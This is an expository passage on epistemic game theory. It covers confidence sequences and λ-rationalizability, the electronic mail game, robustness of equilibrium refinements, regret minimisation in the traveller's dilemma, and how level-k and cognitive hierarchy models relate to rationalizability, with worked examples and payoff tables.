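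A high value does not show that anyone reasoned well, either. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose each side half the time. Two people who ignore the payoffs and flip their coins would score 1 over a long enough run.

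## Confidence that falls at higher orders of belief

Common *p*-belief requires Ann to be as sure of what Bob thinks she thinks he thinks as she is that Bob is rational, and few people are. Germano and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence λ1, λ2, λ3, ..., with a separate probability for each order of belief. Predictions then depend on whether confidence levels off at a high value or falls to zero.

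### Elimination with a confidence sequence

The concept covers games in which players may also be uncertain about payoffs. Each type has a fixed belief about the payoffs and about the others' types. A conjecture has to agree with that belief, and it adds a view of what each of the others' types will do. The elimination runs as follows:

1. Round 1 keeps, for each type, the actions that are best replies to at least one such conjecture.
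2. The theorist then discards every conjecture that gives a probability below λ1 to the others' choosing actions that survived round 1 for their types. Round 2 keeps the best replies to the conjectures that remain.
3. After each later round *n*, the theorist discards the conjectures that give a probability below λ*n* to the actions that survived round *n*, and runs the next round with the rest.

Discarded conjectures do not return, so a conjecture used in round 10 has to meet nine requirements at once. The actions that survive every round are λ-rationalizable. Several familiar concepts are special cases:

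| Confidence sequence | Surviving actions |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, ... | Rationalizable |
| *p*, *p*, *p*, ... | *p*-rationalizable |
| *k* ones, then zeros | (*k* + 1)-rationalizable |
| 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, ... | None of the above |

Germano and colleagues prove that the λ-rationalizable actions are exactly those consistent with rationality and common λ-belief in rationality. Under common λ-belief, Ann is at least λ1 sure that everyone is rational, at least λ2 sure that everyone is at least λ1 sure of this, and so on. A referee suggested attaching the numbers the other way round, so that Ann is at least λ1 sure both that Bob is rational and that he is at least λ2 sure that she is. The theorist then has to apply the sequence backwards. The two versions agree for the first three rows of the table, and the main theorems hold for both.

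### The email game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can lead to very different play from common knowledge. Germano and colleagues use a version with convenient numbers. In the usual story, Ann and Bob are generals who each decide whether to attack an enemy. Ann's payoffs are these, and Bob's are symmetric:

| | Bob attacks | Bob does not attack |
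|---|---|---|
| Ann attacks | θ | θ − 1 |
| Ann does not attack | 0 | 0 |

The enemy is strong (θ = −2/5) or weak (θ = 2/5) with equal probability. Ann's payoff from attacking a weak enemy is 2/5 minus the probability that Bob holds back, so attacking is a best reply if that probability is at most 2/5. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, both actions would be rationalizable, and a joint attack would be the better equilibrium for both generals.

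But only Ann learns how strong the enemy is. If it is weak, her computer automatically sends Bob a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. A general's type is the number of messages sent or received by that general, except that Ann's type is −1 if the enemy is strong. Ann's types are therefore odd and Bob's are even.

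Suppose Ann has sent one message and received no reply. There was a 1/2 chance that her message would be lost, and a 1/4 chance that it would arrive but Bob's reply would be lost. She therefore thinks Bob is twice as likely to be type 0 as type 2. Every type *k* from 1 upwards likewise assigns probability 2/3 to facing type *k* − 1 and 1/3 to facing type *k* + 1. Bob's type 0 assigns probability 2/3 to a strong enemy and 1/3 to a lost message.

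Under common belief in rationality, holding back spreads from type to type:

- In round 1, type −1 gives up attacking, because it would lose at least 2/5. Type 0 gives it up too. Even if Bob were sure that Ann would attack, he would expect 2/3 × (−2/5) + 1/3 × 2/5, or −2/15.
- In round 2, type 1 gives it up. Ann knows that the enemy is weak, but she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Bob is type 0 and will hold back. Attacking earns her at most 2/5 − 2/3, or −4/15.
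- In round 3, type 2 gives it up for the same reason, and in general type *k* does so in round *k* + 1.

So no number of messages is enough for an attack. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way and suspected that the problem was the proof's use of induction, since "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning". Germano and colleagues set out to make that suspicion precise.

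### How much confidence the spread needs

Suppose confidence is *p* at every order. Germano and colleagues reason that if Ann is type 1, she assigns a probability of at least *p* × 2/3 to Bob being type 0 and holding back. Attacking is ruled out if this probability exceeds 2/5, so any *p* above 3/5 lets the spread continue.

This calculation assumes that Ann's doubt falls evenly on Bob's types. The formal definition limits only her total doubt, so she may concentrate all of it on the possibility that Bob is type 0 and attacks by mistake. The probability she gives to his holding back can then be as low as 2/3 − (1 − *p*), which exceeds 2/5 only if *p* is above 11/15, or about 0.73. At *p* = 0.7, for example, that probability can be just under 0.37, and attacking then earns her about 0.03. When *p* is above 11/15, every later type must also hold back, because each faces the same calculation.

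When confidence varies by order, type *k* depends on λ*k*, because type *k* − 1 gave up attacking in round *k*. If each order has 90% of the confidence of the one before, the result is this:

| Type | Confidence it relies on | Lowest probability that the other holds back | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.57 | Deleted |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.48 | Deleted |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.396 | Survives |
| 4 and above | 0.656 or less | 0 | Survives |

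Type 3 is the first that may attack. From type 4 on, both types a general might be facing may attack, so the elimination goes no further. If the doubt had to be spread evenly, the elimination would stop at type 5. With confidence falling by only 1% at each order, it stops at type 31.

Holding back also survives for all these types, since each general may expect the other to hold back. Falling confidence therefore makes both attacking and holding back possible again, as they would be if it were common knowledge that the enemy is weak.

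### Small changes in beliefs, large changes in behaviour

The email game is one case of a general phenomenon. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that whenever a type has several rationalizable actions, for each of them there are very similar beliefs under which it is the *only* rationalizable action. They call the case with several rationalizable actions a "knife-edge". The result requires each action to be strictly dominant in some payoff state. It also counts beliefs as similar if they agree closely up to some high order, however much they differ beyond it.

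A variation on the email game replaces the strong enemy with a helpless one (θ = 2), against whom attacking is always best. It keeps the messages, which Ann's computer still sends only if θ is 2/5. Types −1 and 0 now attack whatever they expect from the other general. Type 1 assigns probability at least 2/3 to Bob attacking, so her expected payoff from attacking is at least 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15, and she attacks, as does every later type. After a hundred messages the generals know to a hundred orders that θ is 2/5, just as in the original game, but now they must attack instead of holding back.

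Germano and colleagues prove two theorems about this discontinuity, both for games with finitely many types. The first is that it persists if confidence stays high enough at every order. Suppose that slightly different beliefs select an action, and that it would still be the only survivor if players tolerated losses of up to ε. If payoffs lie between −*M* and *M*, doubts about rationality can offset a loss of at most 2*M*(1 − *p*)/*p*. A confidence of at least 1/(1 + ε/2*M*) at every order is therefore enough to preserve the selection. With *M* = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 95%. The threshold can differ between selections in the same situation. In the email game, holding back spreads if confidence is above 11/15, but attacking spreads in the variation only if confidence is above 14/15.

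The second theorem is that the discontinuity disappears if confidence tends to zero as the order of belief rises, however slowly. Suppose an action is better than the alternatives by some positive margin at every step of the reasoning that supports it. Beyond some order, confidence is so low that the remaining requirements affect only a small part of a player's conjecture, too small to cancel the margin. Beliefs that agree closely with the original ones up to that order therefore still support the action, even if they differ at higher orders.

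Neither theorem determines what happens when confidence levels off at an intermediate value. A constant confidence of 0.7 stops the spread in the email game, but in another game it might be enough for the spread to continue. Confidence that falls to zero stops the spread in every game, because it eventually drops below any game's threshold.

Fading confidence can be a small departure from common belief in rationality if changes in very high-order beliefs count as small, as Weinstein and Yildiz treat them when the beliefs are about payoffs. For example, a sequence that stays at 1 for a million orders and then drops to zero matches common belief for those million orders. This change is enough to remove the discontinuity, but the generals would then need more than a million messages before either could attack. For anyone interested in real behaviour, how fast confidence falls matters more than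 whether it reaches zero.

### Choosing among several equilibria

Many economic models have more than one equilibrium, and economists use refinements to choose between them. One refinement selects the equilibrium that gives every player the highest payoff, which here is the joint attack. Another selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium in which each player takes the action that is best against an opponent equally likely to take either one. Against a weak enemy, that action is holding back, since attacking would earn 2/5 − 1/2 = −1/10.

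Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave an influential argument for risk dominance in 1993. In their "global games", players see the payoffs with a little noise. The same kind of spread as in the email game then rules out every action except the risk-dominant one, even as the noise shrinks toward zero. Weinstein and Yildiz's result undermines this argument, because other small changes in beliefs select other actions. They conclude that a refinement's prediction is robust only if it holds for *every* rationalizable outcome, and such a prediction follows without the refinement.

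Both the argument and the objection depend on confidence persisting at higher orders of belief. If it falls instead, every action that belongs to a strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching) stays possible in all games close enough to the original. A theorist can then pick the joint attack for its higher payoff, or pick holding back, knowing that slightly different beliefs would not make that action impossible. Robustness is then no longer a reason to reject refinements or to favour any of them, so the choice has to rest on something else, such as evidence about how people have played before.

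Other researchers have kept full rationalizability and changed the definition of "similar" beliefs. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris, for example, count beliefs as similar only when they lead to similar behaviour. By that standard, a general is still far from common knowledge after a thousand messages. This removes the discontinuity by definition but does not resolve Rubinstein's doubt about induction.

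### Doubts about how far others reason

Ann may also doubt that Bob reasons far enough to follow the argument. In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) gives each general a maximum number of reasoning steps and a belief about the other's maximum, which they always take to be lower than their own. A general with a maximum of zero does not reason and, in Strzalecki's main case, always attacks. The payoffs also differ. A joint attack on a weak enemy earns 1 and a lone attack loses 2, so attacking is worthwhile only if the other general will attack with probability at least 2/3.

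As before, holding back can spread to types with more messages, but each step requires another step of reasoning. At the edge of the spread, Ann thinks that Bob would hold back only if he is one of the deepest reasoners and her last message was lost on its way to him. If messages go missing with probability ε, the probability that her message was lost, given that she heard nothing back, is 1/(2 − ε), which is a little over a half when ε is small. She therefore attacks if she thinks the probability that Bob is one of the deepest reasoners is at most (2 − ε)/3.

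Limited reasoning alone is not enough to restore the attack, because the outcome also depends on what deep reasoners believe about others. In the simplest level-*k* models, each player is certain that the other reasons exactly one step less, and the number of messages a general needs before attacking grows without limit as the general's own depth increases. Strzalecki proves that if deeper reasoners instead put enough probability on opponents far below them, there is some number of messages after which *every* general attacks, however deeply they reason. This remains true if some generals reason without limit, provided they make up less than a third of the population and know their share.

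The result depends on how people who do not reason at all behave. If they never attack, or toss a coin to decide, nobody else attacks, because others need a probability of at least 2/3 that their partner will attack. Strzalecki also reports an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, in which subjects played a version of the game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds few held back, and nobody did so after six or more messages. As they repeated the game, subjects wanted more messages before attacking, until the number passed the maximum that the experiment allowed. A model of limited reasoning fits the early rounds well, but the later ones look more like the standard theory, perhaps because the subjects had come to expect deeper reasoning from one another.

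*Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) assumes much less about what unsophisticated players do. Players may have beliefs that stop at some order, and a player whose beliefs stop at the first order has a view about payoffs but thinks the other player might do anything. In the earlier table of attack payoffs, a player who thinks θ is equally likely to be 2 or −1 expects it to be ½ on average, so attacking earns an expected ½ if the other player attacks and −½ if not. Both actions are possible for this player, and small changes in the probabilities don't alter that. The conclusion also doesn't depend on higher-order beliefs, because this player has none.

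Someone who has the same view of payoffs and expects to face such a player can also justify either action. So can someone who expects to face *that* person, and so on. Heifetz and Kets use this to construct players who reason without limit, believe that others do, and believe that others believe it, for as many orders as one likes, yet still robustly have several rationalizable actions. In some models of this kind, every strict equilibrium is robust. Both are existence results, showing that a trace of doubt about depth *can* preserve several outcomes, but only if the doubt takes a suitable form. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté*, which extends the work on global games, finds that it is enough for limited depth to be an "extremely remote rumor".

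If the confidence sequence λ*n* falls towards zero but never reaches it, all players can reason to every order and commonly believe that they can. They trust their conclusions less and less as the order rises, and this is enough for several actions to survive.

### Regret and the traveller's dilemma

In *Iterated Regret Minimization*, Halpern and Pass (2013) let confidence in rationality fall much faster and also redefine rationality. Their main example is the traveller's dilemma. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller to request a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the requests are equal, the airline pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, it pays each the lower request, plus $2 for the traveller who made it and minus $2 for the other.

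Asking for 100 is never a best reply, since a traveller can always do better by matching or undercutting the highest request that the other might make. Once 100 is gone, 99 is never a best reply either, and after 98 rounds only 2 is left. (No single request strictly dominates 100, but a mixture does if it puts most of its weight on 99 and rapidly less on each lower number.)

The reasoning requires very high confidence. Suppose Ann is 97% sure that Bob will ask for $2 and gives the other 3% to his asking for $100. If she asks for $2, she expects 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 4, or $2.06. If she asks for $99, she gets nothing when Bob asks for $2 and $101 when he asks for $100, so she expects $3.03. Thus $99 and every lower request survive every round of *p*-rationalizability at *p* = 0.97. Slight doubts are enough to make high requests reasonable, but they don't single them out, because all 98 requests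 from $2 to $99 remain possible.

Halpern and Pass obtain a single number. The regret of a request, given what the other traveller asks for, is the amount by which the best available request would have beaten it. Their players choose the request whose largest possible regret is smallest. Asking for 96 or more can never cost Ann more than $3 in this sense. If she asks for a lower number *x*, her regret is 99 − *x* when Bob asks for 100, which is at least 4. The first round therefore keeps 96 to 100. In the second round, both the requests Bob might make and the alternatives Ann considers come from this set:

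| Ann asks for | Bob: 96 | Bob: 97 | Bob: 98 | Bob: 99 | Bob: 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 3 |
| 97 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 2 |
| 98 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 99 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 99 | 101 | 3 |
| 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 100 | 3 |

Only 97 survives the second round, and this depends on leaving deleted requests out of the comparison. If Ann could still wish she had asked for 95 when Bob asks for 96, the regret of 97 would be 3, like all the others, and the second round would delete nothing.

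If Ann were sure that Bob would ask for 97, she should ask for 96 and collect $98. Common belief that both players minimise regret therefore cannot justify asking for 97. Halpern and Pass instead give each order of rationality a vanishingly small weight compared with the one before. Ann's main belief is that Bob might do anything. She gives a tiny weight ε to the possibility that he is rational in their sense, ε² to the possibility that he is rational and thinks the same of her, and so on. Each later belief only breaks ties left by the earlier ones. Under her main belief, 96 to 100 are equally good, and the belief with weight ε breaks the tie in favour of 97.

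The regret rule makes the prediction precise. A player who instead maximised expected payoff, and had almost no confidence in the other's rationality, could make any request from 2 to 99.

The prediction fits the data that Halpern and Pass cite well. Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies for this game. Of the 45 who named a single number, 33 asked for 95 or more and only 3 asked for 2. A request for 97 earned the most against all the submissions, $85.09 on average, while a request for 2 earned $3.92. In experiments by Monica Capra and colleagues, requests were lower when the reward for undercutting was larger. Minimising regret implies this pattern, whereas the rationalizable request is 2 for any reward above $1. These results don't show that people think in terms of regret, because payoff maximisers with a little doubt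 about each other would also be expected to make high requests.

When the rule chooses between equilibria, it favours the less risky one. Halpern and Pass point out that in a game where two players earn *k* each by both choosing *a*, 1 each by both choosing *b*, and nothing otherwise, the rule selects *a* whenever *k* is above 1, with no separate appeal to mutual benefit. But in that game *a* is the less risky choice as well as the better one. When the two generals commonly know that the enemy is weak, a general's regret is 3/5 for attacking alone and 2/5 for holding back while the other attacks. Minimising regret therefore leads both to hold back, without any messages being sent.

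## Beliefs that opponents reason fewer steps

Each of Strzalecki's generals believes that the other reasons fewer steps than he does. The most widely used models of how people play an unfamiliar game are built on this idea. They often predict a single action where belief in rationality allows several, but they need an extra assumption about how a player who does not reason at all behaves.

### Levels built on an anchor

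Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel introduced the level-*k* model in the mid-1990s. It starts from an anchor, which is a probability distribution over each player's actions. A level-0 player follows the anchor, and a recursion defines the higher levels:

- A level-1 player is certain that the other player is at level 0, and chooses a best reply to the anchor.
- A level-(*k* + 1) player is certain that the other player is at level *k*, and chooses a best reply to some conjecture about the actions that level *k* might choose.

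Suppose the anchor in the five-number undercutting game is 3 for both players. A level-1 player expects 3 and names 2, a level-2 player expects 2 and names 1, and players at every higher level expect 1 and name 1.

*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) recounts that in Nagel's version, level-1 players think that others pick a number at random. These random players are level 0, and Brandenburger and colleagues note that they may exist only in the minds of level-1 players. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) distinguishes how level-0 players actually behave from how others believe they behave, and only the belief affects what higher-level players do.

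Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004. In this model, a player believes that the opponent may be at any lower level. A level-*k* player knows the relative frequencies of the lower levels but assumes that nobody is at level *k* or above. If *f* is the distribution of levels in the population, the player therefore gives each level *t* < *k* the probability *f*(*t*) / (*f*(0) + ... + *f*(*k* − 1)).

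Suppose the anchor is on 3 and each level is half as common as the one below it. A level-2 player thinks the other player is at level 0 with probability 2/3 and at level 1 with probability 1/3. She therefore thinks 3 is more likely than 2, and names 2. A level-3 player gives level 0 a probability of 4/7, and a level-4 player gives it 8/15. This probability stays above 1/2 for all higher levels, so every level above 0 names 2. If level 1 is more common than level 0, level 2 and all higher levels name 1 instead.

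### Where the precision comes from

A level-2 player with the anchor on 3 is rational and believes the other player rational. These two conditions alone allow Ann to name 1, 2 or 3, but the level-2 player names only 1. The table makes the same comparison for other numbers of steps and other anchors:

| Steps | Allowed by rationality and belief in rationality | Level-*k* choice, anchor on 3 | Level-*k* choice, anchor on 5 | Level-*k* choice, all numbers equally likely |
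|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In any game, as in the table, every level-*k* choice is *k*-rationalizable. A level-1 action is a best reply to some conjecture, so it survives the first round of deletion. A level-2 action is a best reply to a conjecture that opponents play level-1 actions, so it survives the second round, and so on. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) proves a version of this for games with uncertain payoffs, and describes the anchor as determining the path level-*k* play takes through the rationalizable sets.

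All the extra precision thus comes from the anchor. In the undercutting game, varying the anchor from 1 to 5 produces, at each level, every number that the corresponding round of deletion allows, so a theorist who doesn't know the anchor can't rule out any more numbers than deletion does.

The level that an observer assigns to a choice also depends on the anchor. A player who names 2 is at level 1 if the anchor is 3 and at level 3 if it is 5. If the anchor makes all numbers equally likely, no player above level 0 names 2.

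Cognitive hierarchy players sometimes choose strategies outside the matching set. In the example where each level is half as common as the one below it, a level-4 player still thinks it more likely than not that the other player will name 3. The level-4 player therefore names 2, which is deleted in the fourth round.

### Belief in rationality when all beliefs start from an anchor

The comparison may seem unfair to belief in rationality, because it lets Ann hold any beliefs, whereas the level-*k* model admits only beliefs derived from the anchor. Brandenburger and colleagues remove this difference by putting the anchor into a type structure. Their 1-types hold the anchor as their conjecture, 2-types are certain that the other player is a 1-type, 3-types are certain that the other player is a 2-type, and so on. Every type belongs to at least one of these groups. The structure is as rich as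 the anchor permits, because for every belief that assigns probability 1 to *k*-types, there is a (*k* + 1)-type that holds it.

In such a structure, rationality and (*m* − 1)th-order belief in rationality yield exactly the *m*-rationalizable actions rather than level-*k* play. This is true for any anchor, and the same result holds when beliefs are unrestricted.

The reason is that being a 2-type fixes what Ann thinks Bob *expects*, but leaves open what she thinks he will *do*. With the anchor on 3, she is certain that he expects 3 from her. If she also thought him rational she would have to expect 2 from him, but rationality alone does not require her to think so. She may be certain that he will name 5, and then she rationally names 4. From there one can construct a type for each step:

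| Ann's type | Certain that Bob is | and that he names | She names | Her belief in rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-type | a 1-type | 5 | 4 | None |
| 3-type | a 2-type like the one above | 4 | 3 | First order |
| 4-type | a 3-type like the one above | 3 | 2 | Second order |
| 5-type | a 4-type like the one above | 2 | 1 | Third order |

All of these types hold beliefs built on the anchor, and each names the *highest* number that remains after the corresponding round of deletion. Similar types name the lower numbers, so restricting players to anchored beliefs excludes none of the numbers that remain.

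The *k*-types do choose exactly the level-*k* actions if the theorist imposes different conditions on different types. The 1-types must be rational, the 2-types must be rational and believe the other player is rational, and in general the *k*-types must be rational and believe in rationality up to order *k* − 1. In the example, a rational 1-type names 2, so a 2-type who believes that Bob is rational expects 2 and names 1.

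Brandenburger and colleagues are wary of this as a foundation, because a researcher who may tailor the conditions to each type's beliefs could end up justifying any solution concept. A more concrete problem is that some types belong to several groups. Ann may be certain that Bob will name 3, which makes her a 1-type, and also certain that he expects 3 from her, which makes her a 2-type. If she names 2, she meets the condition for 1-types. But she fails the one for 2-types, because a rational Bob who expected 3 would name 2. The structure doesn't determine which condition applies to her.

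The theorem also limits what an experimenter can infer from a player's level. Brandenburger and colleagues consider a game in which three players each name a whole number from 1 to 5, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the anchor makes all combinations equally likely, level 1 names 2 and every higher level names 1, so an experimenter would attribute a choice of 3 or 4 to level 0. But even when every belief is built on that anchor, 4 is consistent with rationality, and 3 is consistent with rationality and first-order belief in it. An experimenter would attribute a choice of 2 to level 1, though it is consistent with second-order belief in rationality.

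In Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's 11–20 game, each of two players asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. If level 0 asks for 20, level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on down to level 9, which asks for 11. Level 10 asks for 20 again, because nobody can undercut 11. Every amount is therefore rationalizable, so a player classified as level 1 may still hold common belief in rationality.

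### A player's level and the order of reasoning

If a level does not measure reasoning about rationality, it is useful to number the two separately, as *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) does with *k* and *n*. The level *k* is only a label, whose meaning comes from what a player with that label believes about the other player's label. The order *n* counts steps of reasoning about rationality in the same way as the rounds of deletion, with rationality alone as order 1.

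For this to work, level-0 players need to fit into a model in which everyone is rational. Liu and Ziegler give them a constant payoff, so that anything they do is a best reply. Players at all other levels have the payoffs of the original game, and their beliefs meet two conditions:

- A player who thinks the other may be at level 0 expects a level-0 player to follow the anchor.
- A player considers only levels below their own possible.

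The players commonly believe that everyone's beliefs meet these conditions. The procedure then eliminates pairs of a level and an action. In each round, an action survives for a level if it is a best reply to some conjecture that meets the conditions and gives probability 1 to pairs that survived the previous round. Liu and Ziegler call the surviving actions downward rationalizable. If the anchor is 3, level 1 names 2. Every higher level may name 1 or 2, because a player at those levels may still think the other is at level 0 and will name 3.

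Two refinements tighten the condition about lower levels. Under L-rationalizability, each player is certain that the other is exactly one level below. Under C-rationalizability, each player's beliefs about levels follow the truncated distribution of the cognitive hierarchy model. L-rationalizability gives these numbers in the undercutting game, again with the anchor on 3:

| Player's level | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 or more |
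|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1 |

Liu and Ziegler prove that, in every game, the player may choose any *n*-rationalizable action when *n* is less than *k*, but only level-*k* actions when *n* is at least *k*.

The anchor affects a level-3 player only if she reasons to order 3. Suppose Ann is at level 3. She is certain that Bob is at level 2, that he takes her to be at level 1, and that a level-1 player expects the anchor. To predict Bob's choice from the anchor, she must also believe that he is rational and that he believes a level-1 player would be rational. If she lacks either belief, only the ordinary deletions remain.

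A player's level is only an upper bound on the reasoning that the player can use. Reasoning beyond order *k* changes nothing for a level-*k* player, because the actions of all lower levels are settled by then, and often fewer steps are enough. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu 2024) gives the example of two players who each try to guess two thirds of the average of their guesses. The lower guess is always closer to that target, so guessing 0 can never lose, and a level-50 player sees this as quickly as a level-1 player.

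The first row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the usual reading of levels. A level-1 player names 2 even after reasoning to every order, although the fourth round of ordinary deletion removes 2, because they are certain that the other will name 3 and further reasoning about rationality does not change that belief. A level-4 player who stops at order 3 may also name 2, so the same choice can come from an unlimited reasoner at a low level or a limited reasoner at a high one.

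If repeated deletion leaves each player a single action, any player whose level is at least the number of rounds required takes that action whatever the anchor. Here deletion takes four rounds, so the anchor doesn't affect the actions of players at level four or higher.

C-rationalizability likewise reproduces cognitive hierarchy play once *n* reaches *k*. Liu's earlier paper also covers Lin and Palfrey's version, from *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, in which players move in turn. But C-rationalizability is less closely linked to ordinary belief in rationality than L-rationalizability is. Under L-rationalizability, for every order of reasoning there is some level whose choices are consistent with that order in the original game. This can fail under C-rationalizability. In the cognitive hierarchy example where each level is half as common as the one below, every level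 names 2 at every order, so no level is consistent from order 4 onwards. In a game by Liu and Ziegler, no level is consistent even at order 2.

### What survives every anchor

Theorists rarely know the anchor. If they allow for all possible anchors, then at every level downward rationalizability excludes only the unjustifiable actions, even with unlimited reasoning and common belief in rationality.

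To prove this, take any justifiable action and let the anchor be a conjecture to which it is a best reply. A level-1 player then chooses that action. A level-100 player may choose it too, because the conditions allow a player to be certain that the other is at any lower level, including level 0. In the undercutting game, for example, a level-100 player may name 4 if the anchor is on 5. Conversely, no player above level 0 chooses an unjustifiable action, because each chooses a best reply to some conjecture. Liu and Ziegler conclude that if a market's rules should work for any anchor and any level, their designer should rely on the participants' rationality but not on anything participants might infer from the rationality of others.

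The same is true of C-rationalizability in most games if the theorist also allows for every distribution of levels, because level 0 may then make up nearly the whole population. The only other requirement is that every justifiable action be the *unique* best reply to some conjecture.

L-rationalizability is different, because a player above level 1 can no longer fall back on level 0. For every anchor, level-*k* choices stay within the *k*-rationalizable set, but there may be actions in that set that no anchor produces. Liu and Ziegler show this with the following game:

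| | Bob chooses *L* | Bob chooses *C* | Bob chooses *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses *U* | 6, 3 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses *M* | 0, 3 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| Ann chooses *D* | 4, 0 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |

All six actions are rationalizable. Bob's *L* is a best reply only if he thinks *U* and *M* equally likely and rules out *D*. He can therefore choose *L* at level 2 only if *U* and *M* are both level-1 choices for Ann under the same anchor. But *U* is at least as good as *D* only if *L* has a probability of at least 2/3, and *M* is at least as good as *D* only if *C* has a probability of at least 2/3. No anchor can satisfy both conditions, so a level-2 Bob never chooses *L*.

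Rationalizability has no such requirement. *U* need only be a best reply to one conjecture and *M* to another, and Bob can then assign any probabilities to the two. *L* does return at level 3. If the anchor has Ann choosing *U* and *M* with equal probability, all three of Bob's actions are possible at level 1 and all three of Ann's at level 2, so a level-3 Bob can expect an even mixture of *U* and *M*.

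### Two actions that never come back

Liu and Ziegler (2026) report in *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* that Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland had already found a game with four actions for each player in which a rationalizable action stays excluded at every level above 1, under every anchor. That result is for the model in which each level replies only to the level just below. Liu and Ziegler ask how small such a game can be when players have more freedom. In their version, level 1 replies to the anchor, and a higher level may reply to any mixture of actions from all the lower positive levels. Level 0 must be left out because the argument about downward rationalizability would otherwise bring every action back.

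They answer with this five-by-four game, again with Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob: *a* | Bob: *b* | Bob: *c* | Bob: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: *e* | −1, 4 | −1, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Ann: *f* | −1, 4 | −1, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Ann: *x* | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: *y* | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Ann: *h* | 2, 4 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Every action is a best reply to some conjecture, so every action is rationalizable. Ann's *x*, *y* and *h* are best against *c*, *d* and *a* respectively. Her *e* is best if she gives *c* probability 2/5 and *d* probability 3/5, and *f* is best if these probabilities are reversed. Bob's *a* is best against *e*, *b* against *x*, *c* against an even mixture of *e* and *x*, and *d* against an even mixture of *f* and *y*.

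Ann can justify *e* or *f* only by giving weight to both *c* and *d*. If she rules out *d*, *x* is better than both *e* and *f* because it earns more against each of *a*, *b* and *c*. If she rules out *c*, *y* is better than both for the same reason. So the question is whether *c* and *d* can ever both be among the actions that Bob takes at positive levels.

A single anchor can make *c* or *d* a best reply for Bob at level 1, but not both. Whatever his conjecture, his expected payoffs from *a* and *b* add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. His expected payoffs from *c* and *d* add up to at most 3, so if the two were tied, each would be at most 1½, and *a* or *b* would be better.

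Suppose that *d* is the missing one. Three facts keep it out:

- Bob chooses *d* only if he gives weight to both *f* and *y*. Without *f*, *b* would be better, and without *y*, *a* would be.
- Ann's level-1 choices cannot include both *f* and *y*. The two could tie for best only if *c* and *d* each had probability 1/3, and both would then earn 4/3, less than the 2 she gets from *h*.
- As long as Ann rules out *d*, neither *f* nor *y* is a best reply, so whichever of them was missing at level 1 cannot enter later.

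Bob thus waits for an action that Ann will take only if she already expects *d*, and the same is true at every later level. If *c* is the missing action instead, the same argument applies with *e* and *x* in place of *f* and *y*. So under every anchor, one of *c* and *d* never appears at a positive level, and *e* and *f* never appear above level 1.

Rationalizability keeps all these actions because it starts with every action and deletes only those without support, and each action in the circle supports another. The level-based process starts with a few actions and adds those they support, so it can never add the actions in a circle that needs two of its members at the start.

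Neither prediction contains the other, however. In the undercutting game with the anchor on 5, a level-2 player names 3, which is not rationalizable.

Liu and Ziegler, who prepared the formal results with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, prove that any such game needs at least four actions for each player and a minimum of nine in total, so a four-by-four game is too small. They examine which of a player's actions can be best replies to the same conjecture. Suppose Ann has three actions and all actions in the game are rationalizable. Then either some conjecture makes all three optimal, or the actions form a chain in which the middle action can be optimal together with either end action, but no conjecture makes both end actions optimal.

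In the first case, the theorist uses that conjecture as the anchor, which makes all three actions level-1 choices. In the second, one anchor makes the middle action and one end action level-1 choices. The other end action is a best reply to a single action of Bob's. The anchor for Bob's level-1 beliefs is separate, so the theorist can choose it so that he takes that action at level 1. All three of Ann's actions are then available by level 2. Once all of one player's actions are available, all of the other player's become available too. With four actions each, there are six possible patterns instead of two. Suitable anchors deal with most of them, and a result by Jonathan Weinstein about strict dominance rules out the last combination.

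Few real games will share the exact circumstances this example depends on. But it shows that allowing every possible anchor does not make level-based reasoning equivalent to rationalizability, even when players may mix the lower positive levels freely.

### What the models assume about opponents

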